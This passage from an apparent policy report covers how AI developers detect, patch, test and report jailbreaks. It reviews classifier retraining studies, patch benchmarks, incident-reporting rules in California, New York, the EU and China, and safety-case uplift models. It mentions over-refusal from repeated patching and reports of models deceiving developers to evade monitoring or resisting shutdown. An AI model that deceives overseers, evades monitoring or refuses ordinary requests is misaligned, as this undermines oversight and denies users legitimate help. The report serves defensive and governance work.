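Later studies tested whether repeated retraining works over months and what its downsides are. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not retrain it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The detector was then retrained every week on the new prompts, using its own classifications as labels so that nobody had to label the data by hand. With the threshold set to block one harmless prompt in a thousand, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining, and using human labels instead did no better.

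This was an easy test in some ways. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were samples from just 76 prompts on one website, weighted by how popular each was at the time, so the test mostly covered a limited set of prompts whose popularity rose and fell. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

The researchers also tried to save money by retraining the detector less often or on less data. Monthly retraining worked as well as weekly when the first month of data had human labels. With only a week of labelled data to start from, the detector's own mistakes mattered more, and retraining less often made it worse. Using only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about saved computing but removed the benefit of retraining. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than without retraining.

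The most detailed account of retraining in a live product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier for screening conversations with AI models. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it has updated the classifier since April 2026. A typical round takes about 16 hours:

1. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and collect at least 30 examples (2 hours).
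2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples (5 hours).
3. Automated checks remove bad samples and keep more of those that the current classifier gets wrong (3 hours).
4. Eight high-end chips retrain the classifier, and the system tests it (6 hours).

If the new version narrowly misses the required score, an extra stage of training adds about 8 hours. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat by hand, and Sangfor's team could handle three or four threats a month. In two months the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. Staff took over after it failed twice on an attack in a less common language. It failed because the models that write the training samples are weak in such languages.

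These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the threats included gambling advice and claims about disputed territory, so they are better evidence about routine content moderation than about weapons. The classifier also handles only single requests and single exchanges, while a serious cyberattack may take hundreds of turns. Still, 16 hours is a useful figure for how long it takes to retrain a small classifier once the team has the examples and tools.

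Some researchers have tried to automate the first step too. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that flags prompts unlike anything in its training data and then trains itself on them. The classifier typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never detected two of the six, because the requests were in ordinary language and only their subject was new. Sangfor keeps a person at this step, partly to make it harder for an attacker to feed the system false examples.

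Anthropic went further and changed the design of its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions by having testers try to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Version | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of live requests refused |
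|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system saves compute by sending only some conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the last version, a probe checks all traffic using almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of it. Combining the two also improved detection, because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

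The cost clearly fell, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the oldest version and one in 198,000 on the newest. If the two versions were equally hard to break, a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour would still occur by chance about one time in seven. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak for the newest version that worked fully on all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

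### Tests that a fix should pass

A fix should at least block the reported prompt, but a filter that searches for one distinctive phrase could do that. The fix also has to stop variants that the engineers didn't train on. Ideally, someone who didn't write the training examples should write these variants, because a language model given the same instructions twice will tend to produce the same kinds of variant.

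*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical template for testing a fix. It collects 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models gave harmful help. For each case, it tests a patched model on 30 prompts: the original, 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours. The variants include rewordings, translations and changes to punctuation or spelling. Half of the harmless neighbours keep the original's structure, and half keep its alarming words.

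A good patch blocks the original prompt and allows harmless requests that resemble it. Suppose the original prompt is a request for five ways to break into a parked car with household tools. The patch should still allow a user to ask for five ways to clean a parked car with household tools, or what to do after somebody breaks into their car.

Canesse and colleagues tried four methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. Some blocked most harmful variants of the reported prompt but also made the model refuse many similar, harmless prompts. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, hardly changed. A developer that tested only the reported prompt and a general exam would have approved these patches, and users would have been the first to find that the model refused harmless prompts.

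Sangfor tries to prevent this during training. When the classifier is trained on a new harmful subject, every harmless sample is also about that subject, such as a request for material that discourages gambling. If the harmless samples were about unrelated things, the classifier could learn to block any mention of gambling and still score well.

A fix should also leave the defences against older attacks intact. Sangfor retrains from the same starting model each time, using the data it has kept from every earlier threat. It releases a new version only if the version scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and its score on each older threat falls by no more than 5 points. The score used is F1, which penalises both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests.

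Under the 5-point rule, Sangfor compares each version only with the one before, so a score could fall by 30 points over six rounds without any release breaking the rule. In practice, the score on the earliest threat fell only from 96.65 to 96.24 over the next five versions. Comparing each release with the best earlier version would still be safer, and so would replaying every jailbreak reported so far.

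A classifier that passes these tests when tested on its own may still fail as part of the whole system, for example because an earlier filter never sends it the relevant conversations. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes testing safeguards both separately and together. It also reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the results are conservative.

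Finally, someone outside the team that built the fix should try to break it. The person who reported the jailbreak is a good choice because they know which other approaches nearly worked, and can often tell within an hour whether the fix blocks the technique or only their wording. They may also have a reason to exaggerate if a new finding would earn another bounty, so the developer should ask for prompts that it can run itself. An independent team has less reason to exaggerate but needs time and access. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5, so although the fix may work well, only OpenAI can vouch for it.

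### Small error rates and large traffic

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible. But suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day:

100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000 refusals a day

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and its classifier refuses 50,000 of them. If 1,000 of the day's requests are dangerous and the classifier catches 950, the other 49,050 refusals, about 98% of the total, are false positives. At 0.38%, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for Anthropic's first published version of these classifiers, the service would refuse 380,000 requests a day.

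These refusals affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails may never see one. If only 1% of requests concern biology, chemistry or computer security, and all the refusals are among them, then one in twenty of those requests is refused.

The refusals added by successive fixes can also add up. A patch that raises the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points makes this service refuse another 10,000 requests a day, which may be acceptable if the patch closes a serious vulnerability. Twenty such patches in a year would take the rate from 0.05% to 0.25%, although each looked harmless when the developer approved it. A developer can avoid this by adjusting the classifier's threshold after each retraining to keep the total refusal rate where it was, as Peng and colleagues did when they retrained theirs. This adjustment may let some other attacks through, so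 the developer has to test for those as well.

Ordinary test sets are too small to measure these differences. Given 1,000 harmless prompts, a classifier with a 0.05% error rate has about a 39% chance of blocking at least one, and a classifier with a 0.1% error rate has about a 63% chance, so one such test would hardly distinguish them. This is the main reason to run a new classifier in shadow mode. Anthropic ran the version that refused 0.05% of requests in shadow mode for a month, starting on 1 December 2025.

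### Whether patching ever ends

Each fix covers one family of attacks, and attackers can move on to another. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two automated techniques that weren't in its training data. It caught more than 99% of familiar jailbreaks, but among the new attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% from one technique and 14% from the other. Peng and colleagues cite the view that a decade of work and thousands of papers on defending image recognition systems brought only "limited progress". The Frontier Model Forum calls training against known attacks a cat-and-mouse dynamic, and warns that a model patched many times can become too cautious and refuse ordinary medical questions.

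Patching is worthwhile even if it never ends, as long as it makes jailbreaks harder to find and they stop working sooner. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak every 30 days on average, at random times, and each works for 14 days. They would then have at least one working jailbreak about 37% of the time. If the developer fixed each one in 2 days instead, this would fall to about 6%. If new jailbreaks also took twice as long to find, it would fall to about 3%.

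There is some evidence that newer versions of a safeguard take more effort to break. In Anthropic's tests, the jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find in the oldest version, while the only one found in the next version took 100 hours. The second figure comes from a single case, and the testers reported their own hours. Attackers who have to disguise their requests more heavily may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard science questions under two attacks that had worked on the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a skilled attacker can keep more of the model's ability.

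Faster repairs shorten only the part of the exposure window that comes after discovery. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for 60 days, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens the whole window by only about 5%. For many developers, better detection would therefore help more than faster retraining. Piet and colleagues built a monitor for this purpose. When an answer looks harmful, the monitor removes the harmful request from the prompt, inserts ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. If it does, the rest of the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak, even if it looks unfamiliar. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the harmful attacks that the detector mostly missed. At a 1% false positive rate, it would block too many people if it acted alone, but analysts could use it to decide where to look.

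The right response also depends on the kind of harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker has to keep using the jailbreak for a long time. A long cyberattack may fit, because a fix on the second day can interrupt it. If a few answers are enough to cause a disaster, even a two-day window may be too long. The developer then needs safeguards that work before anyone reports a problem, and perhaps tighter limits on who can use the model.

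Developers can also sometimes block more than one family of attacks at a time. When Anthropic let its classifier read questions and answers together, many disguises became harder to use, including some that nobody had tried. More training examples of coded answers could not have done this, because the classifier would still have been judging answers without the questions. If reports of the same kind of weakness continue after several patches, the developer should probably stop collecting examples and look for a flaw in the design.

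## Who must be told, and when

A developer may have to tell the authorities about a vulnerability before its engineers have fixed it. This depends on whether someone has only found the vulnerability, has misused it, or has hurt people by misusing it. Most reporting rules apply only once people have been hurt.

Suppose that on 1 March a tester shows a developer a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help making a toxin. On 5 March, the developer searches its logs and finds that a user has already obtained such help. On 20 March, it learns that this user has poisoned four people, all of whom survived. The table shows what the developer would have to report under three sets of rules and under a stricter proposal from 2025.

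| Rule | Jailbreak found, 1 March | Misuse found, 5 March | Four people hurt, 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing, because too few people were hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| EU code of practice | A revised model report, if the jailbreak undermines the case for the model's safety | The same | An incident report by 4 April |
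| Ortega's proposal | A notice by 2 March | Another by 6 March, if the misuse weakens a safety claim further | Another by 21 March, on the same condition |

### State laws in the US

By August 2026, three US states had passed laws about frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

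- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" occurs.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

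A jailbreak with no known harm fits none of these. Even one that has hurt people would normally qualify only under the second kind, which covers harm from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Four poisonings are far below that threshold. A lawyer could argue that smaller harms may also result from such a risk, but a developer that would rather not report could easily read the text as excluding them.

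The definition is even narrower for hacking. Expert-level help from the model is enough for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a member of a criminal gang directed each step of a cyberattack by a jailbroken model, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the attack, even if it caused $2 billion of damage.

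SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this duty applies only if a critical safety incident has already occurred. On 5 March in the example, the developer knows that a user may be about to make a toxin, but nobody has been hurt yet, so the 24-hour rule doesn't clearly apply. Any responsible developer would call the police anyway, and its response plan should provide for that call instead of relying on the statute.

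Oddly, the law covers near misses caused by a model but not those caused by a user. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the incident can be reportable even if nobody was hurt, but if a user gets past the same monitoring, the incident is reportable only if somebody was hurt. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of its models acting deceptively, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). These cases could fall under the fourth kind of incident, depending on the circumstances.

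SB 53 is stricter than the severity scales for jailbreaks in one respect. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. This resembles the scales' test of capability gain, but the information has to be available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't avoid a report by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, an argument that a moving baseline allows.

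Two other parts of the law could lead to the disclosure of an unfixed vulnerability. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If it knows of a working jailbreak for biological weapons and tells customers that its safeguards block all such requests, it is probably breaking the law, but it can comply by saying nothing. The law also protects certain employees who warn the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. These protections are for employees, so they would do little for an outside researcher who had signed a bug bounty's non-disclosure agreement.

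Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Since so few events qualify, these summaries may contain little, and they won't show how many serious jailbreaks developers found or how long the fixes took. The definitions leave out a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. That is a high-risk event in the ordinary sense of the words, and a California State Assembly committee described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events" and deal with them in time.

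New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, a shorter deadline than California's. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by including critical failures of a developer's technical controls, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, developers might have had to report a serious universal jailbreak even if it had harmed no one. The final version is closer to California's law, so they probably won't have to report such a jailbreak until it has done great harm.

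### Rules in Europe and China

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it can help a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and the chapter's ninth commitment deals with serious incidents. According to a summary by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The developer must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action, and keep the records for at least five years.

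These reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The shortest deadline applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the longest to serious harm to a person's health. There is no minimum of 50 victims, so the four poisonings would count. But a serious incident requires harm, so a jailbreak that nobody has misused doesn't qualify.

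A separate duty in the same chapter can apply earlier. Before releasing a model, a developer gives the AI Office a model report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Serious incidents and near misses are among the possible grounds. If the report relies on tests in which experts needed weeks to find a universal jailbreak, and somebody then finds one in six hours, the developer should revise the report even if nobody has used the jailbreak.

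Of the rules in force or soon to be, this one comes closest to covering a vulnerability before it does harm, but it is slow. The developer has a reasonable time, rather than a fixed number of days, to update its report, and it decides for itself whether the jailbreak was serious enough to require an update. A jailbreak could appear, spread and stop working before the AI Office received the revised report. The duty helps keep the official account of a model's safety accurate, but a regulator couldn't rely on it in an emergency.

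In China, the duty to report depends more on content and misuse than on harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a provider to remove unlawful content promptly, retrain or adjust its model where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. In the example, the developer could therefore owe a report on 5 March, two weeks before anyone was hurt. The rules would presumably produce many more reports about forbidden opinions than about toxins because, as the institute notes, they are meant to control information and aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks.

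### Reporting every weakened safety claim

A much stricter system would set the reporting deadline from the moment the developer discovers the vulnerability. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that US law require such a system. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a version of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable). The developer might claim, for example, that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws, and support this with tests on such people.

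After release, an incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in the safety case. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. The power to issue such orders would be especially useful against a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because each company may otherwise wait for the others to act.

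Ortega bases the proposal on three industries where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people and operators must report near misses. In 2024, the operator of a nuclear plant in Connecticut notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment structure had been out of operation for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down. Genetic engineering laboratories must report an organism that escapes containment even if it never comes close to making anyone ill. In aviation, some equipment failures are reportable even when the plane lands safely.

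A safeguard on an AI model is a similar backup. If it fails when no attacker is trying to get past it, nobody is hurt, but the failure still shows that the protection is weaker than the developer thought. Under SB 53, the authorities would normally hear about the failure only if an attacker exploited it before the developer fixed it and did enormous damage.

The 24-hour limit also has precedents. Nuclear operators have between 1 and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report an escape. Ortega acknowledges that a developer may not understand an incident that quickly, but an agency may have to warn others at once, such as electricity companies if the model has helped somebody attack the power grid. The first notice would therefore be short, describing what led to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done about it. It wouldn't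 need to include the jailbreak prompt, so the agency wouldn't have to store working attacks.

The test for an incident is harder to apply than Ortega suggests. He rejects an OECD definition that includes events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, because staff responding to an emergency may not know what is plausible. But they may not know what weakens a claim either, and he doesn't say how strong the evidence would have to be. The nuclear rules avoid this problem by listing physical events, such as the activation of an emergency cooling system, so nobody has to judge how much an event changed their confidence in the plant.

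Whether a new jailbreak counts as an incident would depend largely on how the developer worded its claims. OpenAI thinks that universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model, so it would be foolish for the company to claim that its own model has none. Claiming that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable would be safer for the company, but that claim is so broad that one more jailbreak would hardly affect it. A numerical claim would work better. If a developer had claimed that expert testers need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, finding one in six hours would clearly be an incident, and finding one after 60 hours wouldn't be.

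Ortega admits that his proposal gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because each additional claim could fail. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require at least some high-level claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would stop a developer from leaving out a whole category of danger, but reviewers would also have to require claims that a test could contradict.

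Ortega expects the burden to be small for developers whose models pose no threat to national security, since most events involving AI don't weaken any claim. It could be larger for frontier developers, because jailbreaks are much more common than nuclear near misses. Suppose ten developers each confirmed 40 reportable jailbreaks a month, and each notice took two hours to prepare. Each developer would spend 80 hours a month on notices, about half of one employee's time, which a large company could easily spare. But the agency would receive 400 notices a month, or about 20 every working day, and would have to find the few that needed action.

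Severity ratings could reduce the number of urgent notices an agency receives. Developers could report jailbreaks in the top two levels within 24 hours and send a monthly list of the rest, with related ones grouped together. Developers would then have a reason to rate jailbreaks low, so the agency would need to check a sample of the lower ratings. Monthly reporting would lose some early warnings, because several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one, but it would give officials time to read the urgent notices.

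### Voluntary sharing

Developers can share information even when no law requires it, and other developers often need it more urgently than the government does. CERT/CC told X about the Inception jailbreak roughly a month after it told some of the other companies. If the first company to learn of such a jailbreak told the rest the same day, they could all start work at the same time.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it covers jailbreaks for biological weapons or serious cyberattacks but not every jailbreak.

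As of late 2025, the Future of Life Institute could not establish how the agreement worked or how much its members used it. It also found no public evidence that xAI, now SpaceXAI, systematically shared such information with other companies. This is a serious gap because xAI's Grok 4.5 later did worst in FAR.AI's tests, so the company might have gained the most from other developers' warnings.

Sharing a vulnerability can be awkward for a company, since competitors learn that its safeguards have failed and can tell customers so. The recipients also need enough detail to test their own models. A full prompt lets them do this within minutes, but it puts a working attack in more hands. A general description is safer, but the recipients then have to reconstruct the technique. A reasonable compromise would be to send a description to every member at once, and the prompt only to a named security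 contact at each company.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse, which could extend voluntary sharing beyond the Forum's members. Its value for safeguard failures will depend on whether it accepts reports of jailbreaks. If it handled only ordinary software flaws, it would exclude them, as several developers' own disclosure programmes do.

Some developers have also made promises to governments. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A serious jailbreak with no available fix could meet that description, but the company makes the assessment itself and has stated an aim rather than a commitment. Anthropic has made notice commitments to the US government. The institute found no such commitments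 from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

### What the public can see of response plans

Customers who build products on a model, and people whom its misuse could harm, have an interest in knowing what the developer will do when a safeguard fails. SB 53 gives them some of this information by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". But these are the same incidents that developers have to report, so a framework can meet this requirement without mentioning jailbreaks that have done no harm. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law also sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

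The frameworks that developers published before the law took effect were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the frameworks were often too vague for a reader to tell whether the planned responses would be adequate. Some of the criteria came from industries with decades more experience, which would explain low scores, but not scores this low. The Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

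SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites an August 2026 finding by an organisation called Guidelight AI Standards that few of the top AI labs had published containment response plans. Those plans are for emergencies in which a model resists human control and the developer has to shut it down, so the finding is only indirect evidence about plans for jailbreaks. However, both kinds of plan need a tested way to withdraw a model and people with the authority to do it.

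A developer that publishes no plan may still have one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal incident response plans, thresholds for escalation and staff on call, and that it could roll back a model worldwide or restrict its tools. It had used the rollback on an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Z.ai gave more specific answers. It said it could return to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Nobody outside Z.ai has confirmed its answers.

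Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a plan secret. SB 53 allows them to redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If a plan stated how many blocked requests lead to a ban, an attacker would know how many attempts to make from each account. A list of the people who can restrict the model would help a criminal impersonate one of them. These reasons don't apply to the whole plan. An attacker gains very little from knowing that the company held a drill in May or that one person on duty can switch off a feature. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

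Legal caution is probably another reason developers leave deadlines out of their plans. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. A company that promises to contain every top-rated jailbreak within 24 hours could face a civil penalty if it takes 30, while one that promises to respond "promptly" faces little risk. Although the law makes published plans more trustworthy, it also makes specific plans riskier to publish. ARI's blueprint for federal legislation would hold every covered developer's framework to minimum federal standards. If those standards required a stated deadline for containing a serious jailbreak, developers could no longer protect themselves by omitting one.

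## How to judge whether a plan is sufficient

A deadline for containing jailbreaks is useful only if it is short enough. Twenty-four hours may be plenty for a jailbreak that helps with a months-long project, but too long for one that gives an attacker everything they need in a single answer. To judge a plan, somebody has to estimate how much harm could happen while vulnerabilities are open and compare it with how much risk the developer is willing to accept. A plan is sufficient if

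*ordinary risk* + *risk added while vulnerabilities are open* ≤ *the developer's limit*

These quantities all cover the same period, such as a year. The ordinary risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards work as designed, because a patient attacker will sometimes get something useful anyway. The added risk covers the exposure windows of all the vulnerabilities the developer should expect in that period, including those that nobody will report. Harm that attackers could have done just as easily without the model doesn't count.

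Whether a response plan is sufficient depends partly on how often the safeguards fail. If the safeguards fail once a year, the developer may be able to take a week over the repair, but if they fail every week, the same repair time could reach the limit in a month or two. FAR.AI's results, which ranged from no universal jailbreaks to hundreds, suggest that this frequency differs greatly between developers. A plan that was sufficient for one model may also be too slow for a more capable successor, because each day of access is more useful to an attacker.

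### What developers have put in writing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the closest a developer has come to this criterion. It set a standard for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of the standard's seven requirements was "rapid remediation", which meant Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough to prevent the overall system from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability" to cause a catastrophe.

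This wording ties the speed of the repair to the harm that could happen in the meantime. It sets no deadline in days, which is defensible because the tolerable time depends on the model. But it also doesn't quantify "meaningfully", so an outsider couldn't have told whether a five-day repair met the requirement.

Under a footnote to the red-teaming requirement, the pass mark would depend partly on how good Anthropic's monitoring was and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. A developer that responds slowly would therefore need safeguards that are harder to break. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not meet the standard at once, it would use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers or switching to a less capable model for one subject. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic also promised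 to prepare procedures for severe jailbreaks and to rehearse them.

Anthropic outlined such a procedure in October 2024, in a plan it described as non-binding. Staff would patch the jailbreak, and if they couldn't do so immediately, they would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules. In 2025 Anthropic said it had developed "a range of rapid response options" and hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

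In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that some of the countermeasures the company had planned for more capable models would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

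Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains neither the rapid remediation requirement nor the promise to run exercises. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, bug bounties and threat monitoring. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that its measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to do this itself but doesn't guarantee it.

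Under the earlier wording, Anthropic had to show that its repairs were fast enough. Most of what remains of that requirement is the word "sustainably", from which a reader has to infer that repair speed matters. An attacker who loses a jailbreak after two days hasn't got around the safeguards sustainably, while one who keeps it for two months probably has.

The new policy improves reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers how well its protections work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The report must also explain noteworthy departures from the protections described in the previous one, even temporary departures. A serious jailbreak that stayed open for weeks might therefore come to light, but perhaps only months later, because only new and more capable models require an earlier update. The rewrite mainly affects what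 outsiders can hold Anthropic to, and the company may respond to jailbreaks just as quickly as before.

OpenAI's standard is vaguer. In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, OpenAI says it won't deploy its most dangerous models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework again. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure.

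Google DeepMind's position is similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a company research paper rather than its binding framework, proposes that developers justify each deployment with a safety case showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". This puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves open how low the risk must be.

A developer could read any of these wordings as calling for a repair within two days or within two months. To choose between those times, it needs a way to use the strength of its safeguards to estimate harm.

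### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an estimate for a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant through an API and wants to show that the harm the assistant adds stays below a threshold. Kirk and Davies of the UK AI Security Institute are among the co-authors, and the method follows the institute's five principles. The attackers are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

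The developer starts by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need to make, and a red team tries to get them answered, in any order and with any wording. The developer pays the testers for succeeding, and they hold no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester showing the number of requests answered after a given number of hours.

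Account bans would distort this measurement, because testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team determines the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

Patching also complicates the test, because testers can use a jailbreak faster than a real attacker. The hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers and model on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A real attacker may be able to use only about three answers a day because of other work, so a jailbreak found on Monday might give them three answers before it stops working. A tester could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. To keep the test realistic, the developer patches after every three answers or every 24 hours,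 whichever comes first. The result then reflects the speed of the response as well as the strength of the safeguards. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can give variations of each one to several testers to measure the patching more times.

The next step converts this effort into expected harm. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation an uplift model. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly risk is

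*R* = *N* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*N* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful attempt. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of succeeding after working for time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

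Safeguards lower the risk by making attempts take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If the red team's results imply that getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the same work takes 60 days, and many people will give up before then.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, and each one who finishes the work has a 2% chance of causing the harm. Half would persist for the 20 days the work takes without safeguards, but only one in ten would persist for the 60 days it takes with them. That makes 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02 with them. If there would be 0.01 a year without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.09 without safeguards and 0.01 with them.

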